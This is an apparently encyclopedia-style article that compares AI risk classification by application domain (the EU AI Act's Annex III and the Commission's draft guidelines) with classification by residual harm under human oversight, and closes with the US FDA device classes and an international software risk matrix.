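# Classifying AI risk by application domain or by the harm that remains under human oversight

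## Risk tiers, residual risk and human oversight

AI risk classification sorts AI systems into risk tiers, legal or policy categories that determine how strict the duties on a system are. Legislatures, regulators and some developers of the most capable models use such tiers. Many schemes use domain-based classification, which assigns tiers by the area and purpose of use, such as recruitment or border control. Others set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stricter safeguards regardless of use. A scheme can also use residual risk, the probability and severity of the harm that remains after safeguards and human supervision. The same system can fall into different tiers depending on the basis used, and much of the difference comes from how schemes treat human supervision.

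### What a tier decides

Regulators cannot examine every AI system closely, and for most systems they have little reason to. *Risk levels*, a guide to the EU's AI Act from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, says that the vast majority of AI applications pose no particular risk, including spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and AI in computer games. These applications face few rules or none. The legal reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 26* from the Act's preamble, is that the type and content of the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks.

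A system's risk tier determines whether a company is banned from selling it, must test and document it before selling it, or only has to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Two almost equally dangerous systems can face very different requirements if they fall on opposite sides of a tier boundary.

Someone also has to assign the tier early, often before the system has any users. At that point the provider knows the system's intended purpose, which the Act's definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) take from the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. But nobody yet knows how carefully a particular hospital's staff will check the output at the end of a night shift.

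### Harm before and after safeguards

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI law. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The AI Act defines risk the same way but covers a wider range of harms. Its "serious incidents" include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so an unlawful hiring decision can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

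Inherent risk is the probability and severity of harm before accounting for safeguards or supervision, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. The ISO/IEC guide lists supervision among the measures that reduce risk, along with protective devices and training, and it treats the chance of avoiding or limiting harm as part of the probability. So in ordinary safety engineering, a competent supervisor makes a system less risky. The definitions do not settle whether the system should also be in a lower tier, which is a policy choice.

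Residual risk depends on whose measures are counted. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrotechnical terms, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. In radiology, an AI provider can build in a stop button or display a confidence score, but the hospital has to supply the radiologist, along with the time and authority to disagree with the output. A provider that calls its product low-risk because "a clinician reviews every result" is taking credit for the hospital's measures.

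### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, override or stop a system while it is in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as deliberate monitoring and intervention. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective.

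*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms for human oversight: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. If a radiologist must check every result before anyone acts on it, the radiologist is in the loop. If the tool ordered the patient queue on its own and a radiologist stepped in when something looked wrong, the radiologist would be monitoring with the power to intervene. A safety officer who checks several weeks of results and notices that accuracy is slipping is doing later review.

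The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Later review cannot help a patient whose scan an AI tool has already misread, but it can lead the developer to retrain the tool, which lowers the error rate for later patients.

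### A formula for the harm that remains

The catch rate is the share of harmful errors that people notice and correct in time. With it, a simple formula gives the average harm to expect from a system under supervision:

**expected residual harm = uses × harmful error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity**

The harmful error rate is the share of uses in which the system makes an error that would do damage if nobody stopped it. Severity is the average damage from one such error, in whatever unit the analyst chooses.

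Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a close relative of this formula, which they call a Bayesian risk decomposition:

**E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the chance that the system fails on a given decision. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the expected severity when harm occurs. Their product is a loss per decision, so multiplying it by the number of decisions gives the total loss. The middle term equals (1 − catch rate) if every failure that nobody stops causes harm. Srivastava and Sah make the same assumption when they equate the middle term with the probability that a failed output is carried out.

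Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. In a nearly automatic process, 85% of failures go through, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. When people review all approvals above $10,000 and catch 85% of failures, the loss drops to $225,000. The model fails equally often in both cases, so the whole saving of $1,050,000 depends on the reviewers. But their 85% catch rate is an assumption, and Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to future work. If the reviewers caught only 30% of failures, the saving would shrink to $225,000 a month, compared with the $100,000 a month that the example allows for review.

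The decomposition also assumes that harm comes only from failure, and that the failure rate does not depend on how automated the process is. Neither assumption is safe. A system can hurt people while working exactly as designed, or because someone misuses it, and reviewers who look for errors may not notice either. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a follow-up that proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise a system, keeps those routes to harm separate and lets the failure rate vary with how an organisation sets the system up.

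The same work breaks the catch rate into three conditional probabilities: that someone detects the failure, that they intervene in time, and that the intervention contains it. If reviewers spot 90% of errors, act in time on 80% of those, and contain 90% of what they act on, their catch rate is only about 65%. EDPS gives an example in which the intervention comes too late. A system picks out people for arrest and search, and by the time a human check leads officers to release a suspect, the arrest has already happened.

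A catch rate can mislead in other ways. Srivastava points out that the formula understates the remaining harm if reviewers mostly catch errors that would have done no damage. A reviewer who rejected every output would also have a catch rate of 100%, but would make the tool useless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. Only better sensitivity catches more errors without raising more false alarms. The formula leaves out the harm that false alarms cause, such as unnecessary treatment after a reviewer wrongly overrules the AI's reading of a scan.

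### Two systems compared

An invented example shows how the formula affects a ranking. It compares a hospital scan tool with a general chatbot, which differ in almost every respect that matters for classification. The severity points are arbitrary units.

| System | Uses | Harmful errors | Catch rate | Severity per error | Residual harm | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital scan tool, careful review | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 90% | 50 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
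| Hospital scan tool, weak review | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 40% | 50 | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| General chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 0% | 5 | 5,000 | 0.005 |

Before accounting for human review, the scan tool has 10,000 points of expected harm and the chatbot has 5,000. Careful review reduces the scan tool's figure to 1,000, a fifth of the chatbot's. If the catch rate drops to 40%, the scan tool's figure rises to 6,000, and it is again the more harmful of the two. They are equal at a catch rate of 50%. A regulator who wants to rank them by total residual harm therefore has to know whether the radiologists' catch rate is above or below 50%, which can't be determined from the tool's intended purpose.

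The ranking is different when harm is measured per use. Even under careful review, one use of the scan tool carries 20 times the expected harm of one use of the chatbot, and the radiologists would have to catch more than 99.5% of errors to reverse that. Both measures are legitimate, because a patient deciding whether to trust a scan cares about harm per use, while an authority with a limited number of inspectors has good reason to care about total harm. A scheme meant to follow risk should specify which measure it uses, especially since the number of uses is often unknown when the provider assigns the tier.

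The severity scores also deserve some suspicion. If a harmful chatbot answer rated below 1 point instead of 5, the carefully reviewed scan tool would score worse on both measures. Srivastava assesses harms such as lost dignity or autonomy separately, rather than putting a price on them and adding them to financial losses. This is more honest, but it makes ranking harder because it doesn't produce a single number.

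An average catch rate can also hide rare disasters. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes before its operators halted it, which Srivastava and Sah use as their main case. A burst of related errors can exhaust the people meant to respond, so a catch rate from ordinary working days may be a poor guide to the worst day.

### Whether a tier should count the human

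A scheme gives credit for oversight when it lowers a system's risk tier or reduces the duties that apply because a human supervises the system. A scheme can refuse this credit by setting the risk level first and then using it to decide what supervision is needed. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) follows this order and matches closer human involvement to higher risk. Srivastava also classifies systems by inherent risk and uses residual risk later, when someone decides whether to approve the system.

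There is a good practical reason for that order. If a high tier obliges a hospital to keep its radiologists checking, and their checking then lowers the tier, the hospital no longer has to maintain the checks that justified the lower tier. Giving credit for oversight can also reward weak engineering. A scan tool with a 0.2% error rate and no reviewer has the same expected residual harm as the tool with a 2% error rate and reviewers who catch 90% of errors, but the second tool's harm stays at that level only while the reviewers maintain that catch rate. EDPS warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies deploying a defective system.

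However, giving no credit for supervision puts the well-supervised and the badly supervised hospital in the same tier, although one does six times the harm of the other. It may also send inspectors to the scan tool while the chatbot does more harm unwatched. The EU AI Act largely accepts these drawbacks by classifying systems from a list of uses. Other regimes treat the supervisor's role as one factor or as the deciding one.

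A scheme that does give credit for human oversight needs a figure for the catch rate, and the easiest way to get one is to assume it. The assumed rate can be far from what happens in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had formal authority to override it. But according to EDPS, the advisers were overworked and undertrained, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Even where managers support review, it can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and apply effective oversight accordingly.

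The alternative is to measure how well oversight works with the time, information, skill and authority that reviewers actually have. Srivastava would give credit for oversight only after testing reviewers with planted errors at a realistic workload, and would give none where the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action. By the standard statistical bound that Srivastava uses, reviewers would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted errors to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than one in ten, and 299 out of 299 to show that they miss fewer than one in a hundred. Srivastava concedes that the tests are costly and open to gaming, and nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions.

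Anyone designing a classification scheme must therefore decide whether tiers should account for human oversight and, if so, whether to use the effectiveness the provider assumes or the effectiveness someone has measured. In the invented hospital, residual harm is 5,000 points higher at the measured catch rate of 40% than at the claimed rate of 90%, a difference equal to all the harm from the chatbot.

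## The EU AI Act: a list of uses that gives no credit for human involvement

The EU AI Act calls its strictest tier short of a ban "high-risk", and Article 6 provides two routes into it, both based on what a system is for. Under one route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, and if those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. Medical devices enter the tier this way. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amends the Act, excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

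The other route is Annex III, a list of uses with 25 entries across eight areas. It applies to stand-alone systems, such as a program that scores loan applicants.

| Area | Entries | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Identifying people at a distance by face or gait |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and training | 4 | Deciding who gets a place |
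| Employment | 2 | Recruiting or selecting staff |
| Essential services and benefits | 4 | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | 4 | Helping to examine visa or asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | 2 | Assisting judges |

The list is exhaustive, and it is narrower than the area names suggest. An AI tool that plans a school's timetable operates in education, but timetabling is not one of the four education entries, so the tool is not high-risk. Small differences in purpose can also decide the tier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport's chip. The gate falls outside the biometrics entry because it only confirms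 a claimed identity, but it would fall within the entry if it also compared the face with a criminal database.

### Human involvement and intended purpose

The European Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help companies and national authorities apply Article 6. Paragraph 70 makes intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether an Annex III system is high-risk. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or area of use, so it has no effect on the tier. Human oversight is a requirement that applies once a system is classified as high-risk. Under paragraph 71, a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

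Suppose three employers buy the same program for scoring job applicants. At the first, a recruiter reads every application in full and often departs from the score. At the second, a recruiter glances at the score and clicks "confirm". At the third, the program rejects applicants automatically. The Act classifies the program as high-risk at all three companies, regardless of how many of its errors a recruiter catches.

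Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems under set conditions. In paragraph 88, the Commission says that nobody separately assesses whether a system poses a significant risk, or any risk, beyond those conditions, so a provider also can't use excellent test results to leave the tier. Conversely, a system that meets a condition can leave the tier even though, as the Commission concedes, certain risks might remain. An inspector who thinks an exempt tool is dangerous has to show that it doesn't meet the condition.

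A provider could contest this interpretation of the Act. Article 6(3) first exempts listed systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, and then gives the conditions. One could read the opening words as a separate test, with the conditions as illustrations. The Commission's reading seems more natural, because the Act says that the exemption applies where a system meets any of the conditions. But the Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

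The text may also change. The AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a Commission help page, describes it as a draft that was open for comment until 23 July 2026. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

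Article 6(3) contains four exemptions, and a system needs to meet only one. In all four, the AI should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission wants providers to read the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The simplest case for exemption is a narrow procedural task. A school may use AI to sort applications by the grade each child is applying for, because the sorting does not assess who deserves a place. A visa office may use software that scans documents, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. If the same software also labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", the provider loses the exemption, because the labelling involves a value judgement that could influence the official.

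A system can also be exempt if it improves the result of work that a person has already finished. Software that flags contradictions in a completed report qualifies, but software that proposes a substantially different solution does not. The Commission adds that an improvement should not change anybody's rights or their legal or economic position. This has slightly odd consequences if, for example, a caseworker wrongly refuses someone a disability benefit. A program that polishes the wording of the refusal letter is exempt, while a program that works out that the applicant was entitled to the money and proposes paying it is not, even though it could well prevent more harm. The exemption depends on how much the AI influences the outcome, regardless of whether that influence is good or bad.

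Another exemption covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. The Act's preamble mentions a tool that spots inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The Commission's example is a quality-assurance tool that analyses eligibility checks public officials have already completed, without proposing outcomes in live cases. The tool may flag a decision that differs from earlier ones in similar cases, but it may not replace or influence the official's assessment without proper human review. The Commission takes "proper human review" to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that goes back to the material behind the original assessment.

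Pattern detection is the only exemption that depends on a human check after the AI has produced its output. The provider classifies the system before anyone uses it, so the classification depends on the check the provider plans. If officials later accept every flagged discrepancy without examining it, the review is no longer proper in any useful sense, but the provider will already have written its assessment.

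The remaining exemption covers preparatory tasks, done before anyone starts to assess a case. A benefits office might use a tool that gives the official the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and the office's internal guidelines. The Commission would probably accept this tool as preparatory because it supplies general information and does not analyse or evaluate the applicant's case.

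### Why a recommendation is not preparation

In paragraph 108, the Commission rejects the argument that decision-support software qualifies for the preparatory exemption because it only prepares for a decision that a person makes. An output that informs an official can count as preparatory only if it is a general input, such as supplementary information. If the provider intends the system to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission says that it "plays a decisive role", and the exemption is unavailable.

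When the benefits tool displays the rules on housing benefit, it is preparing the assessment. If the provider adds a line that reads "refuse, 82% confidence", the tool is making its own assessment, which the official then reviews. This is true even if the official writes every decision personally and has full authority to disagree. The important factors are the task's role in the process and how close it comes to the final decision.

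"Decisive" is probably too strong, since an official could ignore every recommendation the tool makes. The rule could rest on the weaker claim that a recommendation can affect the outcome and that the provider cannot know in advance by how much. A provider can at least apply the Commission's test by looking at the tool's output, without studying how officials use it.

Human involvement has a small role under paragraph 71. A provider can get credit for giving the software a small task, and the type and degree of human involvement can help to show what that task is. If a caseworker completed the whole assessment before the software ran, that supports the claim that the software only improves finished work. Checking the software's answer afterwards does not support that claim, however many errors the caseworker catches.

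### Profiling, split systems and self-assessment

A listed system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, and neither is a customs system's assessment of a shipment's risk from its route and contents. But many of the uses listed in Annex III consist of judging individuals, so the profiling rule keeps a large share of listed systems in the high-risk tier whatever their exact task.

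The rule applies even when the people profiled are not those the decision affects. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find departures from its usual hiring patterns, which could qualify for the pattern-detection exemption. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the system is high-risk even though it profiles recruiters rather than applicants.

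Providers also can't escape the tier by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. For instance, a company could divide a hiring product into a document sorter, a search tool and a program that combines their results into a shortlist, then claim an exemption for the first two. The Commission would assess all three as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to agentic AI, meaning systems that coordinate and carry out linked actions. A part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that influence the case.

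The provider first decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It has to write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to a national authority on request. The authority can re-examine the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to look up exemptions in the database. The entries will contain less information than the Act originally required, because the European Parliament and Council removed two items from the registration form in 2026, including the provider's short summary of why the exemption applies.

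### Duties that depend on residual risk

The Act addresses residual risk once a system is classified as high-risk. Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to an acceptable level. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training. In doing so, it must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect deployers to have, and the setting in which they will probably use the system.

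The Act therefore takes some account of how much oversight is realistic. A provider that sells software to overworked benefits offices should not assume that staff will supervise it as attentively as a research team would. But the Act does not specify how much residual risk is acceptable, and the provider makes that judgement first.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum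 if EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, and a provider cannot leave the tier by exceeding what the articles require. The difference between the attentive recruiter and the one who clicks "confirm" can matter for compliance, but the program stays in the same tier at both companies. This partly answers the objection that the Act treats well-supervised and badly supervised systems alike, because its duties leave some room to distinguish between them.

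### Whether the list is itself a judgement of residual harm

One could still defend Annex III as a coarser residual-risk scheme. On this view, the legislators estimated how much harm a typical hiring or border system does under typical supervision, once for each category, so that nobody has to repeat the estimate for each product.

Article 7, which governs changes to the list, gives this reading some support. The Commission may add a use if it falls in one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already there. Under Article 7(2), it must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override a decision or recommendation that might lead to harm. Other criteria include the harm the use has already caused, whether people can realistically opt out, how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, and whether other EU law already prevents or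 greatly reduces the risk. Most of these criteria would also help an analyst estimate residual risk.

The European Commission's first annual review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (20 May 2026), shows how it applies the criteria. One Member State had asked whether self-help therapy chatbots outside medical device law should be high-risk. The Commission pointed to the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and to the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and decided to see how well these provisions work in practice before considering any change. In effect, it counted existing safeguards before judging the risk. It also considered cameras that detect traffic offences as a single category, and declined to add them mainly because the consequences of an administrative offence are less severe than those of a criminal one.

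But this reading has limits. Article 7(2) concerns whether an override is possible, and the advisers in Poland's employment offices could formally override the system. The Act also provides that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, so a deployer's quick corrections cannot help in the cases that matter most. The comparison is with uses already on the list, and the Act gives no figure for the risk of any of them. The Commission also has some discretion in weighing the criteria.

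To remove a use from the list, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Suppose the oversight required by Article 14 made hiring software almost harmless. The Commission might then be able to show that the risk is low, but taking hiring off the list would end the oversight requirement that made the software safe. Protection would fall, so hiring would have to stay on the list.

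The list is therefore best understood as a rough judgement of the harm that remains under other laws and ordinary practice, before the Act's own high-risk duties apply. On that reading, good oversight under the Act is never a reason to relax the Act's requirements.

### The decision not to change the list

The European Commission proposed no amendment to Annex III in its May 2026 review. Many of the Member States it consulted saw no need for changes before the rules applied. It also received 547 responses to a public consultation, about a fifth of which suggested additional uses or areas. The Commission marked several uses for monitoring, including AI companions, mental support chatbots, tenant screening and debt collection.

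The review also drew on 3,791 incidents that an OECD monitor recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU law. The Commission looked more closely at around 30%, and about a third of those, or roughly 380 incidents, probably belonged to the Annex III areas. Many of these matched a use on the list. A considerable number did not clearly match any, and political disinformation, much of it deepfake videos and images, was prominent among them.

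This is weak evidence for deciding which uses are most dangerous. The monitor relies mostly on media coverage, and the Commission acknowledges that the monitor's brief summaries often do not allow a precise assessment. More importantly, incident counts do not give a rate of harm without data on how often people use each kind of system. The data can reveal harms that the list misses, but they cannot show that hiring software does more damage per use than a therapy chatbot.

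The chatbots also show a limit in the procedure, because the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas and does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028. For now, a program that scores job applicants is high-risk even where a diligent recruiter checks every result, while most self-help chatbots are not, although typically nobody supervises their conversations.

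### The case for a list and the case against it

The best argument for a list is that companies and authorities can apply it easily. A provider can classify a product from its own documents before the first sale, and that classification holds in every Member State. Makers of the many products outside the list know that they don't need to analyse the classification further. An authority does not need to find out how attentive a customer's staff are, and a provider cannot change the classification by adding a nominal reviewer to the manual.

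The European Commission says it will treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the company presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A general chatbot could therefore be classified as high-risk because of how its maker advertises it, even if the model and the harm it does stay the same.

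The certainty is easy to overstate, though. The part of the draft on Annex III alone runs to more than 140 pages, and it relies on phrases such as "materially influence" and "proper human review" that people will argue about. A list also changes how providers are tempted to game the system. A provider under the Act is tempted to understate what its software does, whereas a scheme that gave credit for oversight would tempt it to exaggerate the role of its reviewers. For example, a benefits tool that may not print "refuse" could print a selection of "relevant considerations" that all point to refusal. The draft covers this, because such a selection evaluates the case, but an inspector would have to notice it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of "risk hacking" under the Act, a phrase that fits this sort of redescription.

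In *Taking AI Risks Seriously*, Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo and colleagues (2023) make the more basic objection that risk categories tied to broad fields of application can lead to misjudging the size of a risk, particularly for general-purpose AI, whose uses are hard to predict. Some of the Commission's own examples illustrate the problem. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. If the police outsourced the same kind of work to the firm, the heading could apply. A bank's AI that assesses a company's owner as backing for a loan to the company falls outside the credit-scoring entry because the company is the main beneficiary, yet a wrong assessment could hurt the owner as badly as a refused personal loan.

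Novelli and colleagues propose assessing concrete scenarios instead of fixed fields, using a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In this framework, risk depends on how the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the response to it interact. For the hiring program, the hazard might be a score that is biased against older applicants. Exposure would depend on how many older people apply, and vulnerability on how much they need that employer. The response would include the recruiter's review and the chance to appeal. A later paper by the same group, *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), adds a proportionality test for weighing competing values.

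This approach would therefore give credit for oversight, and two employers with the same software could end up with different levels of risk. But somebody has to build a scenario for each system, and somebody else has to check it. An optimistic provider can overstate the response as easily as a catch rate. Novelli and colleagues suggest using their method to decide whether a risk is significant under the Act, but the Commission would not allow that if paragraph 88 stays in the final guidelines. The method would still be useful for the risk management that Article 9 requires.

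Another part of the Act, however, does consider the risk that remains after safeguards. The European Parliament and Council added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system made for this purpose. If a system was not made for this purpose but can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images, the company may not sell it unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them.

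The different treatment has a plausible practical reason. An authority can test an image generator by trying to make it produce the forbidden material. To give similar credit for human oversight, it would have to test the recruiters at every company that buys a hiring program, and retest when the staff changed.

### When the duties begin

No company has yet had to comply with the Act's high-risk rules, so neither side of this argument can cite experience with them. The rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

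The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

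The rules will cover systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterward. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring program that came on the market in early 2027 for years without meeting any of the high-risk duties, including the duty to have someone competent oversee it.

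## Medical devices: classes set by which controls are enough

The EU AI Act classifies stand-alone systems by purpose, whereas US medical device law, in its present form since 1976, classifies a product by how much regulation is needed to be reasonably sure it is safe and effective. This is closer to a residual-risk scheme, because the class depends on whether a given set of safeguards is enough. But nearly all of those safeguards are duties on the manufacturer, and supervision by a clinician is included mainly as an assumption about how people will use the device.

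### The three US classes

The statute, the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, sets tests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can apply in order:

1. The FDA considers general controls, which apply to every device unless a regulation exempts it. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, an overview for manufacturers, includes registration, good manufacturing practice, adverse event reports and recalls among them. If these controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, it belongs in Class I. Manual toothbrushes are exempt even from some of these.
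2. If general controls fall short, the FDA considers special controls, which it usually writes for one type of device. They include performance standards, patient registries, special labels and test data before sale. If the FDA has enough information to write special controls that close the gap, the device belongs in Class II.
3. If the FDA lacks the information to show that either set of controls is enough, the class depends on the stakes. The device belongs in Class III if its maker presents it as supporting life or as substantially important in preventing damage to health, or if it may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Its maker must then get premarket approval, for which the FDA examines the evidence on that particular device.

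A device with equally thin evidence but none of the features in the third step goes into Class I, so missing evidence raises a device's class only when a mistake could matter.

New types of device, those with no equivalent on the market before 28 May 1976, automatically start in Class III "regardless of the risks they pose", according to the FDA's *Reclassification* page. So although the FDA's overview labels Class III "high risk", the class also includes devices that nobody has studied enough to place elsewhere. A maker can get its device out of Class III by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already in a lower class, or by asking the FDA to classify the new type on its merits.

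The FDA accounts for human supervision through the device's label. The statute requires it to judge safety and effectiveness for the intended users, under the conditions of use in the labelling. If the label on a scan-reading program requires a radiologist to read every image, the FDA evaluates the program on the assumption that a radiologist does. The class stays the same even at a hospital where the radiologist barely looks at the images. The statute also requires the FDA to weigh probable harm against probable health benefits, which a calculation of expected residual harm leaves out. A device that injures some patients can therefore still pass if it helps enough others.

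### How image-marking software moved down a class

Medical image analyzers are programs that mark possibly abnormal parts of an X-ray or ultrasound image for a clinician to look at. The FDA approved the first one, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998 and kept these programs in Class III for more than 21 years.

Expert panels met in 2008 and 2009 to discuss how to test the programs, and the FDA published guidance on testing in 2012. It then proposed moving the programs to Class II in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018). By then it had approved 11 devices for mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays. It had received one report of a problem, and there had been three recalls. The only one of these events in the previous ten years was the recall of a device distributed without approval. Similar programs for CT scans, already in Class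 II, had no recalls. The FDA concluded that the two groups were about equally safe and that similar controls should apply to both.

That record is weak evidence of safety. If a program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also overlooks it, the hospital may never find out that the program contributed, so nobody files a report. The case for reclassification rests more on the special controls that the FDA matched to each risk.

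| Risk to patients | Main controls |
|---|---|
| False alarms, which can lead to needless biopsies | Tests showing that readers do better with the program; instructions and expected performance on the label |
| Missed abnormalities | The same tests and labelling |
| Use on the wrong patients or with incompatible scanners | Labelling |
| Clinicians who don't follow the reading protocol | Labelling, including a description of user training |
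| Software failure | Design testing, operating instructions and warnings |

The first of these controls, set out in the FDA's final order *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), requires test results demonstrating that the program improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions. The manufacturer must therefore provide evidence about the clinician and the program together, which the AI Act's classification rules never require.

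A test of radiologists' overall accuracy doesn't measure how often they catch the program's misses, and it could easily hide a drop in that rate. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 patients have cancer, and a program marks 80 of the tumours and misses 20. Radiologists working alone find 75% of the tumours in each group, or 75 in total. With the program, they find 72 of the 80 marked tumours but only 10 of the 20 unmarked ones, because they have started to trust the blank areas. The program passes because they now find 82 cancers instead of 75, even though their catch rate for its misses has fallen from 75% to 50%. In some cases, the FDA's proposal also allows a newer program to rely on a comparison with an older one on the same images, without a new study of readers.

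A commenter on the proposal wanted three more controls: data from actual clinical use, periodic retraining of clinicians, and quality assurance to confirm that the program keeps working as expected. The FDA declined all three. It argued that labelling already dealt with misuse, and that nearly 20 years of experience had produced no signal that studies after sale were necessary. The argument from experience is partly circular, since the FDA had not required the studies most likely to produce a signal. The FDA kept its general power to order surveillance later.

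The order took effect in February 2020. Makers of new image analyzers now notify the FDA before sale and show that they meet the special controls, which is cheaper and usually faster than applying for approval. The FDA did not need the software or the radiologists to improve before it lowered the class, because it had decided that it knew enough to rely on those controls.

Other AI tools have moved to a lower class much faster. In February 2018, the FDA put a new type of radiology triage software directly into Class II at its developer's request, and it later made the classification permanent by rule (FDA, 2020). Between 2013 and 2025, the FDA counts 33 moves to a lower class and 10 to a higher one. The devices moved up include surgical mesh for transvaginal repair and staplers for internal use.

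### An international matrix for software

The US classes cover scalpels as well as software. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, published a framework for software alone. It sorts programs into four categories, with IV the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in the clinician's decision.

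| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

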